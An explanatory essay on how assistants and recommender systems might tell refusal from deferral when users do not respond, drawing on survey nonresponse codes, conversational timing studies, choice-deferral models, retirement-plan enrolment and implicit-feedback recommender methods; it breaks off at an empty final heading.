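# How learning systems tell refusal from deferral when people do not respond

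## What can silence mean?

People often do not respond when recommender systems, digital assistants and software agents make offers or ask questions. Developers still have to decide what the system should do next and what, if anything, it should infer about the person. Suppose an assistant finds overlapping meetings in someone's calendar and offers to move four of them, which would free Thursday morning. The person has not replied a day later.

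Researchers already build and test assistants of this kind. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026), a simulated setting for assistants that offer help unprompted, instructs the assistant to propose specific tasks. Its example of a good proposal is an offer to find a time for a meeting that a colleague has requested by email. In a scenario from *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), a user tells a scheduling agent to get confirmation before it adds anything to the calendar. The agent therefore changes nothing until the user approves, but the rule doesn't specify how to interpret silence.

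Silence is the absence of any recorded response within a stated time, called the observation window. Someone who reads the offer, nods and goes back to work counts as silent because the assistant's log does not record the nod. The length of the window also matters, since an hour will produce far more silence than a week.

### The states behind it

At least six situations could lie behind the missing reply about the calendar:

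- The person never saw the message.
- The person saw it and does not want the meetings moved, now or later.
- The person saw it and would accept at another time, perhaps once Friday's deadline has passed.
- The person agrees and assumes that the assistant will go ahead.
- The person has no opinion.
- The person has a view but cannot give it, because of driving, illness or a lost password.

Pollsters have had to sort cases like these for decades. *Standards Definitions 10th edition* (2023), published by their US professional body, the American Association for Public Opinion Research, lists codes for the ways a survey can fail to get an interview. It separates explicit refusals from implicit ones, such as returning a blank questionnaire or missing an appointment. Non-contact and inability to answer have their own codes. Inability to answer covers a respondent with pneumonia who could give the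 interview later in the survey period, and there is also a code for someone who answers a mobile phone while driving. If nothing comes back and the pollster has not confirmed that the person belongs in the survey, the case counts as "unknown eligibility" rather than a refusal. The scheme has no code for tacit agreement, because a person cannot complete an interview without responding.

AAPOR also recommends counting a broken appointment as a refusal, even if the person never said no, unless there is specific evidence otherwise. Pollsters need a convention like this to calculate comparable response rates, but the classification is poor evidence of what the person would say next month.

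The six states can overlap because they mix three separate matters: exposure (whether the person saw the message), ability to answer, and attitude to the offer. Someone who never saw the message still has an attitude to having meetings moved, or would form one on reading it. *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017) draws a similar distinction for phone notifications, between attentiveness, the attention a person pays to a new interruption, and receptivity, the person's willingness to respond to it. In ordinary use, a person can have one without the other. In *AttenTrack* (2025), people who reported that they "didn't notice" a notification were on average more absorbed in what they were doing than people who deliberately ignored one.

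Even a recorded "no" can come from someone who has not read the offer. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) measured how often programmers dismissed a code suggestion within 0.3 seconds, which is often too fast to have read it. These dismissals made up 8.7% of all rejections when suggestions appeared immediately, and 1.3% when they appeared after a fixed delay.

People often agree tacitly in conversations with chatbots, but they usually show it by what they do next. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined 395 proposals that assistants made in real chats about how to proceed. Users explicitly accepted 7.3% of them, implicitly accepted 41.3%, and neither acknowledged nor built on another 24.3%. Implicit acceptance meant that the user carried on with the proposed activity, which the owner of the calendar has not done. Philosophers disagree about how much agreement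 silence alone can express. *Conversational silence reconsidered* (Klieber, 2024) recounts that Sanford Goldberg accepts that listeners may infer assent from silence when nothing defeats the inference. He rejects Philip Pettit's stronger account, partly because a silent person usually does not intend the silence as a message.

The closest real counterpart to the calendar case is a two-week trial of a chatbot that asked 12 graduate students about their plans each morning and their progress each evening. *Having Lunch Now* (2025) reports that 109 of the 336 conversations (32.4%) ended with the chatbot's last message unanswered. On average, ignored messages accounted for 24.0% of the coded turns in a conversation, accepted suggestions for 8.6% and refusals for 2.5%. A further 3.0% were belated answers to a question from several messages earlier. Some of the gaps may be due to limited attention,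 circumstances or the chatbot's speed, since it could move to another topic before the student had finished answering. These rates can't be generalized to the public, because the trial had only 12 students, nearly all of them computer scientists. Nearly all the students refused something at least once, so they were willing to say no, but they left messages unanswered far more often.

### Refusal and deferral

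Refusal means the person would still decline if the assistant later made the same offer on the same terms. Deferral means the person declines or ignores the offer now but would accept it at some later time. The difference depends on what the person would do in the future, so present behaviour alone, such as a polite "no thanks", cannot show which one applies.

Whether someone has refused or deferred depends on the time horizon. Let A(t) equal 1 if the person would accept the offer at time t, and 0 if not. The assistant makes its offer at time 0, and the period of interest ends at a horizon H. In a deferral, A(0) = 0 but A(t) = 1 at some point before H. In a refusal, A(t) = 0 from time 0 to H, though the person might accept later. Someone who would welcome a tidier calendar only when the financial quarter ends in six weeks has refused if H is one month and deferred if H is two months. Lengthening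 the horizon can turn a refusal into a deferral, but not the reverse.

The offer also has to stay the same. If a person turns down an offer to move four meetings and later agrees to move one, the second answer concerns a different offer and does not show that the first was a deferral. Adding an undo button or lowering the price would also change the offer.

Repeated asking creates a harder problem because it can change the answer. A person who says yes to the fifth request just to end the requests technically meets the definition of deferral. It seems more sensible to ask what the person would have said at that later time without the earlier requests.

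People use "later" loosely when they put off email. In *Characterizing and Predicting Email Deferral Behavior*, Sarrafzadeh, Awadallah and colleagues (2019) found no agreed formal definition of deferral in earlier work. They interviewed 15 people at Microsoft about messages they had seen but left for later. Most counted a message as deferred if they left it for a day, though shorter delays were also common. Time and effort mattered most in the decision to wait, followed by the sender, the number of recipients, the reader's workload and the urgency of the message. One interviewee sometimes delayed replying to avoid seeming too available. Most of these reasons have little to do with whether the reader wants what the email proposes.

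Sarrafzadeh and colleagues found that 26% of replies and forwards in a sample of email logs were not sent straight after the first reading, but later. That figure covers only messages that people eventually acted on, so it does not measure how many unanswered emails were deferrals.

*FocusBuddy* (2026) describes a virtual pet on a water bottle that prompts desk workers to look after their health. One participant ignored two prompts while working on a hard problem, then got up and refilled the bottle at the third, which arrived just after they solved the problem. A log that stopped after the second prompt would have looked the same as the log of someone who was never going to get up.

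### How systems learn what people want

Preference learning means estimating what people want from their choices, ratings, corrections or other behaviour. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put many versions of it into one form. A person chooses an option c from a set C, and better options are exponentially more likely:

P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)), summing over every option c′ in C.

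Here r(c) is the reward, a number for how good option c is by the person's own standards, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. The learning system starts with a range of possible reward functions and gives more weight to those that make the observed choice likely.

Doing nothing can count as a choice in this scheme. Jeon and colleagues treat a person who switches a robot off as having chosen between "off" and "do nothing", so pressing the button is evidence that the robot's planned action was worse than stopping. By the same reasoning, leaving the button alone is evidence that the plan was acceptable. Both inferences depend on the assumed set of options, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a designer who cannot observe the real set may get it wrong. For example, a person who never saw the calendar message could not have chosen "accept", and a program that assumes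 they could will mistake their silence for a decision about meetings.

Implicit feedback is behaviour that a system uses as evidence of preference although the person did not give it as a judgement, such as a click, a purchase or a skipped song. Explicit feedback, such as a star rating, is scarcer because it takes extra effort. *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (Hu, Koren and Volinsky, 2008), which describes a television recommender, explains the basic weakness of implicit feedback. Watching a programme suggests that the viewer likes it, but a viewer who doesn't watch it may dislike it, have been out or never have heard of it. *Signals in the Silence* (Lin, Kamar and Horvitz, 2014) nevertheless used inaction on a crowdsourcing site as evidence against a task, with more weight for tasks so plentiful that workers had probably seen them. Later exposure models directly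 estimate the probability that a person saw an item.

People also ignore things on purpose. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (Li, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 34 users of social media platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, many of whom deliberately used skips and clicks to steer their feeds. To get more variety, a user might scroll quickly past videos of a kind they normally enjoy. The system would then log a lack of interest in something the person likes.

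Developers train a reward model to predict how good people would judge an output or action to be, then use it to train another model. For language models, the training data is usually a set of comparisons in which a person sees two answers and picks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard method, which uses the formula from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. Each answer gets a score r, and the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible. Reinforcement learning then tunes the language model towards high-scoring answers, while a penalty keeps it close to its starting point, a step that *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) also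 describes.

Every comparison in such a dataset has a winner and a loser. A person who closes the window without choosing adds nothing to the dataset unless the developers adopt a rule for turning silence into a label.

### The calendar example in numbers

Bayes' rule shows how much a single silence can reveal. The figures below are invented, but the pattern does not depend on their exact values. Suppose that 20% of users would accept the calendar offer now, 30% would accept it later and 50% never would within the horizon. In each group, 60% of users see the message. Among those who see it, the share who reply is 90% for users who would accept now, 20% for those who would accept later and 40% for those who never would.

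A person who would accept now stays silent if they miss the message (probability 0.4) or see it and don't reply (0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06), for a total probability of 0.46. The same calculation gives 0.88 for "later" and 0.76 for "never". Multiplying each probability by the group's initial share gives 0.092, 0.264 and 0.380, which add up to 0.736, the overall probability of silence. Dividing each product by 0.736 gives that group's share of silent users.

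| The person would | Before the offer | After silence | After silence, if everyone sees the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| accept now | 20% | 12.5% | 3.6% |
| accept later | 30% | 35.9% | 42.9% |
| never accept | 50% | 51.6% | 53.6% |

Silence is mainly evidence against "accept now". It does little to distinguish "later" from "never". There were 60 deferrers for every 100 refusers before the offer, and there are 69 for every 100 among users who stayed silent. If every user saw the message, that number would rise only to 80. The first row would change far more, because 54% of the silent users in the original example never saw the message, so their silence is no evidence about their wishes.

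The small shift towards "later" also depends on the example's assumption that refusers reply more often than deferrers. If the two groups swap reply rates, the shares after silence become 12% for "now", 30% for "later" and 58% for "never", which is a shift towards refusal. If both groups reply equally often, silence doesn't change the ratio between them. A developer would therefore need to know which group tends to reply more often before drawing even a weak conclusion. Response delays, which the example ignores, might provide more evidence.

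### What a wrong guess costs

One serious error is to act on consent that the person never gave. If the assistant in the first version of the example took silence as a yes and moved the meetings, about 88 of every 100 silent users would have their week rearranged when they did not want that done now. The other 12 or so would have said yes if they had answered, but they had not consented either.

The second error is pressing someone who has refused. About 52 of the same 100 users would not accept within the horizon, however often the system repeated the offer. According to *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), repeated suggestions that do not fit a person's preferences reduce trust and can lead people to ignore an assistant or turn off its proactive features. Once people stop reading the messages, their later silences also become harder to interpret.

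Dropping the offer for good causes the opposite loss. Roughly 36 of the 100 would have accepted it later. This loss is easy to overlook because people seldom complain about a message they never received.

Developers build different answers to this question into their software. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) examined the code and prompts of 12 open-source AI companions and assistants, without running them. Miru, a companion app, treats an unanswered message as a reason to send a light greeting. N.E.K.O, another companion, waits longer before its next invitation if the user declines a game. In the assistant Leon, a language model first checks whether a reply was a refusal, and if it was, the program makes similar suggestions less often. Feng and colleagues point out that such a model could mistake a "maybe later" that means no for a deferral, or the reverse, so even a reply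 can be ambiguous.

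## What do people mean when they do not answer?

People interpret silence more reliably in some settings than in others. In spoken conversation, people normally reply within a fraction of a second, so even a one-second pause is informative. A month of silence about a form or an email may reveal almost nothing. Researchers have learned about short silences from recordings of ordinary talk, and about long ones largely from experiments on choice and from company savings plans.

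### Why refusals come late

*The Timing and Construction of Preference* (Kendrick and Torreira, 2015) reprints two invitations from a single phone call that conversation analysts have discussed for decades. In the first, Rose tells Bea to come and see her sometime. Before Rose has finished speaking, Bea says she would like to. In the second, Rose invites her for coffee that same morning. Bea breathes out, says "well", calls the offer sweet, doubts that she can make it and explains that she has to stay near the phone because of a newspaper ad. She never says no, but Rose would probably understand that she isn't coming.

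Analysts call acceptance the "preferred" response to an invitation and refusal the "dispreferred" one. The terms describe how people usually deliver each response, not what they want, so someone who accepts a dinner they dread has still given the preferred response. Refusing puts some strain on the relationship, and people soften a refusal with a delay, a word like "well", thanks or an apology, and a reason. They usually say that they can't come, rather than that they don't want to.

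The delay also gives the person asking a chance to change the question. In one recording, someone asks whether a place has a good cook, hears nothing for 1.7 seconds and adds, "Nothing special?" The person who was asked can now agree by saying "no."

A refusal may also take longer because an apology with an excuse needs more planning than "sure". Planning even a simple utterance takes at least 600 milliseconds, so people who reply faster must have started planning while the other person was still talking. Timing alone can't show how much of a delay comes from tact and how much from planning.

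### How late is late?

Stivers, Enfield and colleagues (2009), in *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, measured how quickly people replied to yes-or-no questions in ten languages, from large world languages to those of small indigenous communities. Each member of the team extracted 350 question-and-response sequences from video recordings of daily life (Dingemanse and Enfield 2014, *Let's Talk*). The mean gap between question and reply across languages was 208 ms. The means for individual languages ranged from 7 ms in Japanese to 469 ms in Danish, according to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*. The medians were lower, ranging from 0 ms in English and three other languages to 300 ms in Danish and two others (Language Log, *Speaker-change offsets*).

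In all ten languages, answers that confirmed what the question suggested came faster on average than answers that did not. Replies also came faster when the questioner was looking at the other person, and when the reply included a nod or a shake of the head.

In one set of 219 questions, confirmations took about 75 ms on average and disconfirmations about 400 ms. Kendrick and Torreira object that a few very slow refusals could produce that difference even if most refusals came as quickly as acceptances, so they looked at the whole distribution of response times. They took 195 replies to requests, offers, invitations, proposals and suggestions from 185 recorded phone calls in English. They counted a reply as an acceptance if any part of it accepted, and as a refusal otherwise, which gave 123 acceptances and 72 refusals. A second coder classified a fifth of the sample and agreed in 87% of those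 cases.

The most common delay before the first word was about 250 ms for both acceptances and refusals. When the delay was measured to the first sound of any kind, refusals started slightly earlier, because people often breathe in before a refusal. The typical refusal was clearly later only when the delay was measured to the first word of the reply itself, after any "um" or "well". It then came at about 600 ms, compared with 300 ms for an acceptance.

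The difference appeared among the slow replies. The counts below are calculated from the percentages Kendrick and Torreira report, and the delay is measured to the first word. An acceptance is qualified if it has a condition, a hedge such as "I think", or an audibly reluctant tone, or if the other person then treated it as not good enough. A flat refusal contains an explicit "no" and nothing to soften it.

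| Reply | All replies | Began after about 700 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Plain acceptance | 87 | 2 |
| Qualified acceptance | 36 | 9 |
| Softened or indirect refusal | 54 | 17 |
| Flat refusal | 18 | 1 |
| Total | 195 | 29 |

Refusals were more common among slow replies (62%) than among all replies (37%), but 11 of the 29 slow replies were acceptances, and three quarters of the refusals had begun before 700 ms. Flat refusals were the fastest group, and a third of them started before the other person had finished speaking. Nearly all the slow replies expressed some reservation, and only two of the 29 were plain acceptances. Kendrick and Torreira therefore argue that delay is related more to how a person words a reply than to whether the reply is yes or no.

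In all 195 cases, the other person eventually answered. Kendrick and Torreira excluded cases where the asker spoke again after a pause or the other person first asked for clarification, because neither allows a clean measurement. This was reasonable for their purpose, but it means the study covers late replies but not missing ones.

### What listeners hear in a pause

Listeners treat slow replies as reluctant. Roberts, Francis and Morgan (2006) played students staged phone calls in which one person asked for a favour, such as a lift, and the other agreed after a gap of 0, 600 or 1,200 ms. The longer the gap, the less willing the second speaker seemed, although the answer was the same. Later experiments found the same pattern in Italian and Japanese.

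Three widely spaced gaps can't show where the change happens, so Roberts and Francis (2013) tested gaps from 200 to 1,200 ms in steps of 100 ms. According to Kendrick and Torreira's summary, ratings did not differ significantly between 200 and 700 ms, then dropped between 700 and 800 ms. That is close to where refusals overtake acceptances in the phone calls. Kohtz and Niebuhr (2017), in *How Long is Too Long?*, found a similar threshold of about 600 ms with 28 German listeners.

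Participants in these experiments rated a speaker whose "yes" they had already heard, so the ratings show that delay makes a yes sound grudging. They do not show how long a gap can last before people expect a no, although the experiments are sometimes taken to show this. We can't tell from the ratings whether participants would have predicted a refusal during the silence, though the asker who added "Nothing special?" evidently did.

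The same gap can also mean that someone didn't catch the question. Kendrick (2015) timed 169 cases in face-to-face conversation where the listener responded with something like "what?" or "huh?". The most common gap before these responses was also about 700 ms. In conversation the confusion clears up within a second or so, because the listener asks for a repeat.

No single threshold fits every community either, so a delay is informative only when compared with what is normal for the people talking. A gap that is average in Danish would sound a little hesitant in Japanese. *Expanded transition spaces*, a study of speakers of Garrwa, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia, cites earlier work on the same recordings in which about half of the silences lasted more than 0.9 seconds. The average gap between question and answer was 0.75 seconds. By English timing, a typical Garrwa answer would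 come late enough to sound like a refusal. By contrast, *Human turn-taking development* cites a more recent comparison of 24 languages in which the average gap between speakers was only 59 ms.

### Refusals without the word "no"

Since refusals so often include thanks and excuses, listeners must be able to recognise them without hearing a "no". Kitzinger and Frith (1999) made this point about refusing sex in *Just Say No?*. Programmes to prevent date rape commonly taught young women to refuse with a clear, direct "no" and no explanation, but they argued that hardly anyone refuses anything that way.

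Earlier researchers' recordings of everyday conversation show that people can recognize a refusal without hearing the word "no". In one, someone offers to teach another person a programming language. After a pause, the other person doubts wanting to get "all that involved", and the first speaker replies that it's really interesting. People try to persuade only someone they believe is unwilling, so the reply shows that the refusal was understood. In another recording, a caller asks whether someone will be in the office on Monday, waits two seconds and then says, "Probably not." Even a "yeah" may not count as a yes. One person who got a weak "yeah" to a request went on to say "please". In a study of more than 100 requests by four-year-olds in Aberdeen, many of the parents' refusals did not include the word "no".

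The second kind of evidence came from focus groups with 58 female school and university students. Many described a bare "no" as rude, arrogant or foolish. They preferred to say they were tired or ill, which presented them as unable rather than unwilling. They also recommended putting the other person off. One participant, Cath, advised saying "no" in the sense of "not now" rather than never, and others suggested "maybe sometime in the future" or "I'm not ready yet".

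People use the language of deferral to refuse. Some of the young women who said "not ready yet" may have meant it, and the words alone don't distinguish them from those who were refusing. The participants discussed the drawback of refusing this way, which is that it invites another attempt.

Kitzinger and Frith conclude that men who say they did not understand such refusals are claiming not to know conventions that they use themselves. Their focus groups could not show this directly, because only women took part, and they talked about refusals rather than being recorded making them. O'Byrne and colleagues (2006) later found support for the argument in two focus groups of young men, who could also recognise refusals that did not contain a "no". Both studies are small, and what people describe in a discussion may differ from what they do.

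Kitzinger and Frith relied partly on a claim that a pause of only 0.2 seconds after an invitation suggests a coming refusal. But later measurements put 0.2 seconds close to the normal gap before any reply, and Kendrick and Torreira found no excess of refusals at such short delays. Kitzinger and Frith's main point still holds, because hearers also had the excuse, the compliment, the tone of voice and the situation to go by.

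### Why these timings don't carry over to messages

Email probably has no equivalent of the 700 ms pause, because what people can infer from a pause depends on conditions that written messages rarely meet.

In a live conversation, the asker knows that the other person is there and has almost certainly heard something. A listener who hasn't understood says so. The sender of an email or a notification often doesn't know whether anyone has read it. The timing of spoken replies also varies so little that a half-second delay is noticeable. Email replies take anywhere from seconds to weeks, often for reasons unrelated to the request, as the interviews at Microsoft showed.

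A spoken conversation stops until somebody speaks. Both people feel the pause, and the silent one knows the other may be interpreting it. Someone who leaves an email unanswered can do other things in the meantime, and someone who wants to refuse politely can write the excuse unobserved. The written refusal may then arrive as soon as an acceptance would have.

Kohtz and Niebuhr's experiment hints at how much listeners rely on context. Listeners' ratings changed with the speaking rate around the pause and with whether silence, breathing or café noise filled it. Someone waiting for a reply to an email cannot hear such cues.

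People misjudge written silence even when they know the other person. *Online Pauses and Silence* reviews research on colleagues who work together remotely. In one study, interpreting silence was the most common problem. It occurred in every team and left people unsure whether the group had reached a decision. Another review found that remote workers tend to judge a silent colleague's motives too harshly. If colleagues who know one another interpret silence badly, a program with only a timestamp has little chance of interpreting it correctly.

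Voice assistants come closer to the original conditions because they can at least detect that someone is in the room. But people may feel no need to spare an assistant's feelings, which would remove one reason for delaying a refusal. A developer would have to measure how quickly people say yes and no to a voice assistant before using that timing.

### Decisions people put off

Outside conversation, people often fail to respond because they haven't decided. Tversky and Shafir (1992), in *Choice under Conflict*, showed that adding an attractive option can make people more likely to put off a decision. They asked people to imagine that they were considering buying a CD player and passed a shop with a one-day sale. When the shop offered a popular Sony player at $99, well below list price, 66% said they would buy it and 34% said they would wait and learn more. A second group could choose between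 the same Sony and a top-of-the-range Aiwa at $169, also well below list price. In this group, 27% chose each player and 46% said they would wait.

The Sony was the same in both versions, so anyone happy to buy it in the first could still have bought it in the second. Tversky and Shafir attribute the extra waiting to conflict, because each player was better in one respect and people had no ready reason to choose either. A third group's answers support this explanation. When the Sony appeared alongside an inferior Aiwa at $105, people again saw two products but faced no hard choice, and only 24% said they would wait.

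Those purchases were imaginary, but in another experiment 80 people earned $1.50 for filling in a questionnaire and could then exchange the money for a prize worth slightly more than $2. 25% kept the money when the only prize was a metal pen, and 53% kept it when they could choose between the metal pen and a pair of plastic ones. Keeping the money was final, so a difficult choice can lead people to turn down an offer as well as to postpone it.

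Conflict is only one reason for choosing nothing. In *Indecisiveness, Undesirability and Overload Revealed Through Rational Choice Deferral*, Gerasimou (2018) works out how to tell three reasons apart by observing the same person with different sets of options. Economists use "choice deferral" whenever a person picks nothing from the set. This is broader than deferral as defined earlier, because it includes people who would never want any of the options.

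Write A for the set of options on offer. Each of Gerasimou's models states when the person picks something from A and when they pick nothing:

- An undecided person can't compare every pair of options. They pick x only if they consider x at least as good as every other option in A. If no option passes that test, they pick nothing.
- A person who finds the options undesirable can rank them all but has a minimum standard. They pick the best option in A if it meets the standard, and otherwise nothing.
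- An overloaded person can also rank everything, but can cope with only so much complexity. They pick the best option if A is simple enough. Adding options never makes A simpler.

In all three models, the person picks a most-preferred option whenever they pick anything. The models differ in what happens as the set of options grows or shrinks.

| Change in what is on offer | Undecided | Nothing good enough | Overloaded |
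|---|---|---|---|
| A single option, alone | accepts | accepts only if it meets the standard | accepts, if one option is simple enough |
| An option joins a set from which the person did choose | may now choose nothing | still chooses | may now choose nothing |
| A clearly better option joins a set from which the person chose nothing | chooses it | chooses it if it meets the standard | still chooses nothing |

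Suppose the calendar assistant proposes two plans for rearranging the week, one that frees Thursday morning and one that frees Friday afternoon, and gets no answer. If the person would accept either plan on its own, their silence came from indecision or overload. If they would ignore each plan even on its own, neither was good enough. To tell indecision from overload, the assistant could add a third plan that is clearly better than both. An undecided person would take it, but an overloaded person might still not answer because they would have even more to read.

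None of the three models alone fits the CD-player answers. A minimum standard can't explain why adding a good Aiwa increased waiting from 34% to 46%. Overload can't explain why adding a poor one reduced it to 24%, if that difference is more than chance. Indecision between products can't explain why a third of the first group hesitated over a single player. The groups probably contained several kinds of people. Gerasimou's method can't be applied to these answers because it needs one person's choices across many sets, and the percentages come from different groups.

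The method also assumes that the person looks at each set of options, and that their tastes and standards do not change while the observer varies the options. An assistant that has sent one message and received no reply has a single observation, which is compatible with all three models. Sending more versions to find out which model fits would add to the overload.

The distinction still matters for what happens later. Someone who finds an offer below their standard will decline it again unless the standard or the offer changes, so they are refusing. Someone who is overloaded may accept on a quieter day. Someone who is undecided is harder to classify, because if they never settle the conflict, they will never accept. They then count as having refused under the earlier formal definition, even though they never decided against the offer.

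### How much inaction is postponement?

A direct test compares people who may stay silent indefinitely with similar people who have to answer. Tversky and Shafir ran a small test of this kind, offering students $5 to complete and return a long questionnaire. Of the students given five days, 60% returned it, compared with 42% of those given three weeks and 25% of those given no deadline.

Students who had more time to return the questionnaire were less likely to return it. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least 35 of every 75 students who failed to return it without a deadline would have done so with a short one, so they did not stay silent because they thought $5 was too little. Without a deadline, they might never have returned it, because a student can intend to do something but keep putting it off for an entire term.

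A simple version of the economic theory of procrastination shows how a person can keep putting off a task they expect to do. Suppose filling in a form takes 10 units of effort, each day's delay loses 1 unit of benefit, and the person gives anything after today only 0.8 of its full weight. Acting tomorrow would mean 11 units of effort and lost benefit, but today those weigh only 0.8 × 11 = 8.8, less than the 10 for acting now, so the person waits. The next day, the same comparison leads to another delay. With effort c, daily loss L and weight β, a person who expects to act tomorrow acts today only if c ≤ βL / (1 − β), which is 4 in this example. If waiting another day would mean missing a deadline and losing a benefit of 100, that loss weighs 80 against an effort of 10, so the person fills in the form.

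*Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2009) reports a large natural experiment that tested the same idea at an American company. Until November 1997, new employees had to return a form within 30 days of joining, stating whether they wanted to contribute to the company's 401(k), a workplace retirement plan. The company then switched to opt-in enrolment by telephone, so anyone who did nothing stayed out. Three months after joining, 69% of employees hired under the old rule had enrolled, compared with 41% of those hired under the new one.

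Under opt-in, 59 of every 100 new employees had not enrolled after three months. If the opt-in group had similar wishes to the group required to choose, about 28 of those 59 would have enrolled had they been required to choose too, and 31 would have stayed out. Nearly half of the inaction was therefore not a considered refusal. However, the groups were hired in different years, and the switch also replaced a paper form with a phone call, so other changes may explain some of the difference.

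It is harder to say whether the 28 points represent deferred acceptance. The form may instead have pushed people into a plan they would otherwise have gone without. A new employee facing a deadline may tick "yes" because the employer appears to recommend it, or just to finish the paperwork. The form also made sure that everyone knew about the plan, whereas some of the opt-in group may have failed to enroll because they never noticed it.

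Two facts suggest that employees who had not enrolled were postponing the decision. The form let them answer "no" as easily as "yes", and a substantial minority did not enrol. Opt-in employees, who never had to fill in the form, also reached on their own after about 30 months the savings pattern that the required choice produced after three. They would have had little reason to do so if the form had mainly created unwanted enrolments.

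That second fact is good but not decisive evidence. Pay and family circumstances change over two and a half years, so some late joiners may have formed the wish to save only after they were hired. People also leave companies, and those who remain may be more inclined to save. The required choice probably mostly brought forward decisions that employees would have reached anyway, though an unknown share of the enrollments came from pressure. The study also can't identify which silent employees were deferring and which were refusing. It gives only a proportion for the group, and a system that relied on it to enroll every silent employee would have been wrong about more than half of them.

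In Carroll and colleagues' model, requiring a choice works best when people are strongly inclined to procrastinate and want very different things. Automatic enrolment does better when people know too little about finance to choose well. If someone doesn't understand the question, a forced answer isn't much more informative than silence.

### Reading late and missing replies

A system can treat a late reply as evidence of refusal, or at least of reservations, if three conditions hold. The person must have received the question promptly. The system must know how quickly that person normally answers this kind of question through this channel. And delay must be more common before a no than before a yes in that setting, as it is on the phone but may not be in a chat window.

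A slow reply is only modest evidence of a refusal. In Kendrick and Torreira's calls, 25% of refusals began after 700 ms, compared with 8.9% of acceptances, which makes a refusal about 2.8 times as likely to start that late. If half of all replies are refusals, a slow start raises the probability of a refusal from 50% to about 74%. If only one in ten replies is a refusal, a slow start raises the probability from 10% to about 24%, so the reply is still most likely an acceptance.

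The wording of a reply is usually better evidence of what the person means than its timing. The delay matters most when the wording gives little information. If a person normally answers the calendar assistant within a minute but this time takes an hour to write "ok", the assistant has some reason to check before it moves four meetings.

People who do not reply are more often delaying than refusing when answering takes effort, there is no deadline, the options are hard to compare and doing nothing leaves things as they are. The $5 questionnaire and the opt-in retirement plan both met these conditions. In such cases, the length of the silence is little help in telling delay from refusal, because the reason for waiting one day still applies the next. Refusal becomes more plausible as these conditions fall away, such as when the person has opened the message, could answer with one tap, is about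 to lose the chance, and has replied to other messages from the same sender in the meantime. The experiments did not test that combination, and even then the person may still be delaying but find it easier to say nothing than to say "not yet".

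## What do recommender systems learn from an ignored item?

Recommender systems go unanswered far more often than a calendar assistant does. In one year, the film site MovieLens displayed films 45 million times to about 22,000 users. *From Preference into Decision Making* (Zhao, Willemsen and colleagues, 2019) reports 1.16 million positive responses, meaning high ratings, clicks for details and wishlist additions. At least 97% of the displays therefore drew no positive response. Developers can't simply discard these cases, because a system that learned only from clicks would have no examples of items people passed over.

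Three older methods still influence how recommenders handle ignored items. One counts every ignored item as a weak "no", another estimates whether the person saw the item, and a third lowers an item's score each time the person passes over it.

### Silence as a weak "no"

In the television recommender that Hu and colleagues built, r is the amount of a programme that a viewer has watched: 0.7 for 70% of it, 2 for watching it twice and 0 for never. The system turns r into two other numbers. The preference p is 1 if r is above zero, and 0 otherwise. The confidence in that preference is

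c = 1 + αr

and α = 40 gave good results. The system then describes each viewer u by a list of numbers x_u and each programme i by a list y_i, and chooses the lists that minimize

Σ c_ui (p_ui − x_u · y_i)² + λ (Σ |x_u|² + Σ |y_i|²)

where the first sum covers every pair of viewer and programme. The product x_u · y_i is the predicted preference, and the λ term keeps the numbers small so that the model doesn't fit accidents in the data.

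A programme watched once gets a confidence of 41 and an unwatched one gets 1, so a single unwatched programme has little effect. Together, though, unwatched programmes can outweigh the watched ones. If a viewer has watched 50 programmes once each from a catalogue of 10,000, the watched programmes have a total confidence of 2,050 and the unwatched ones 9,950. Every unwatched programme gets the same confidence, whether the viewer passed over it every evening or it aired once at 3 a.m.

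### Was the item ever seen?

Liang, McInerney and colleagues (2015), in *Modeling User Exposure in Recommendation*, replaced the fixed confidence with an estimate of exposure. In their model, a person sees an item with probability μ. If they see it, their response follows a bell curve centred on their predicted preference. If they don't see it, the response is always zero. A click proves that the person saw the item. Without a click, the probability that they saw it is

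P(seen | no click) = μN / (μN + 1 − μ)

where N is the height of the bell curve at zero. The model uses this probability as the weight of the non-click. It alternates between estimating exposure and re-estimating tastes until its predictions stop improving.

The higher a person's predicted preference for an item, the smaller N is, and the more likely it is that the person never saw the item. Liang and colleagues give the example of a Radiohead fan who has not played some of the band's songs. Under the model, the fan probably has not come across them. Developers can also base μ on other information, such as an item's popularity or location. If they use location, a New Yorker not visiting a restaurant in New York is stronger evidence about their tastes than not visiting one in Las Vegas.

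The exposure model matched or beat Hu and colleagues' method on records of music listening, clicks on scientific papers, bookmarks and visits to venues. But clicks alone can't confirm its estimates of exposure. A fan who knows a Radiohead album and avoids it produces the same data as a fan who has never heard of it. The model gives the least weight to refusals of items it predicted the fan would like, though these could reveal the most about the fan's taste.

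Wang, Gong and colleagues (2018) object in *Modeling Dynamic Missingness of Implicit Feedback for Recommendation* that such models are static and ignore time. Someone who had no chance to see an item in March may come across it in June.

### A lower score after each showing

The third method needs a record of what appeared on the screen. Lee and colleagues (2014) developed it at LinkedIn, and Pérez Maurera, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues (2024), in *Impression-Aware Recommender Systems*, summarize it as

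new score = old score × d

The old score can come from any recommender. The discount d combines the number of times the person has been shown the item, the days since the last showing and the item's last position on the screen. The system learns from past responses how steep the discount should be. Because the discount depends partly on elapsed time, an item can recover after a break if people in the records respond to it again.

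A simpler rule, called cycling, divides each item's number of showings by three and rounds down. It ranks items from the lowest result to the highest and uses the old score only to break ties. A film shown three times falls below every film shown fewer times, however well it suits the viewer, but it returns to the top once the others have also been shown three times.

Most researchers who have display records treat an ignored item as a negative signal. Pérez Maurera and colleagues found this in 29 of the 44 entries in their classification of the literature. Another 13 treated it as neutral and one as positive.

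### The same film under three methods

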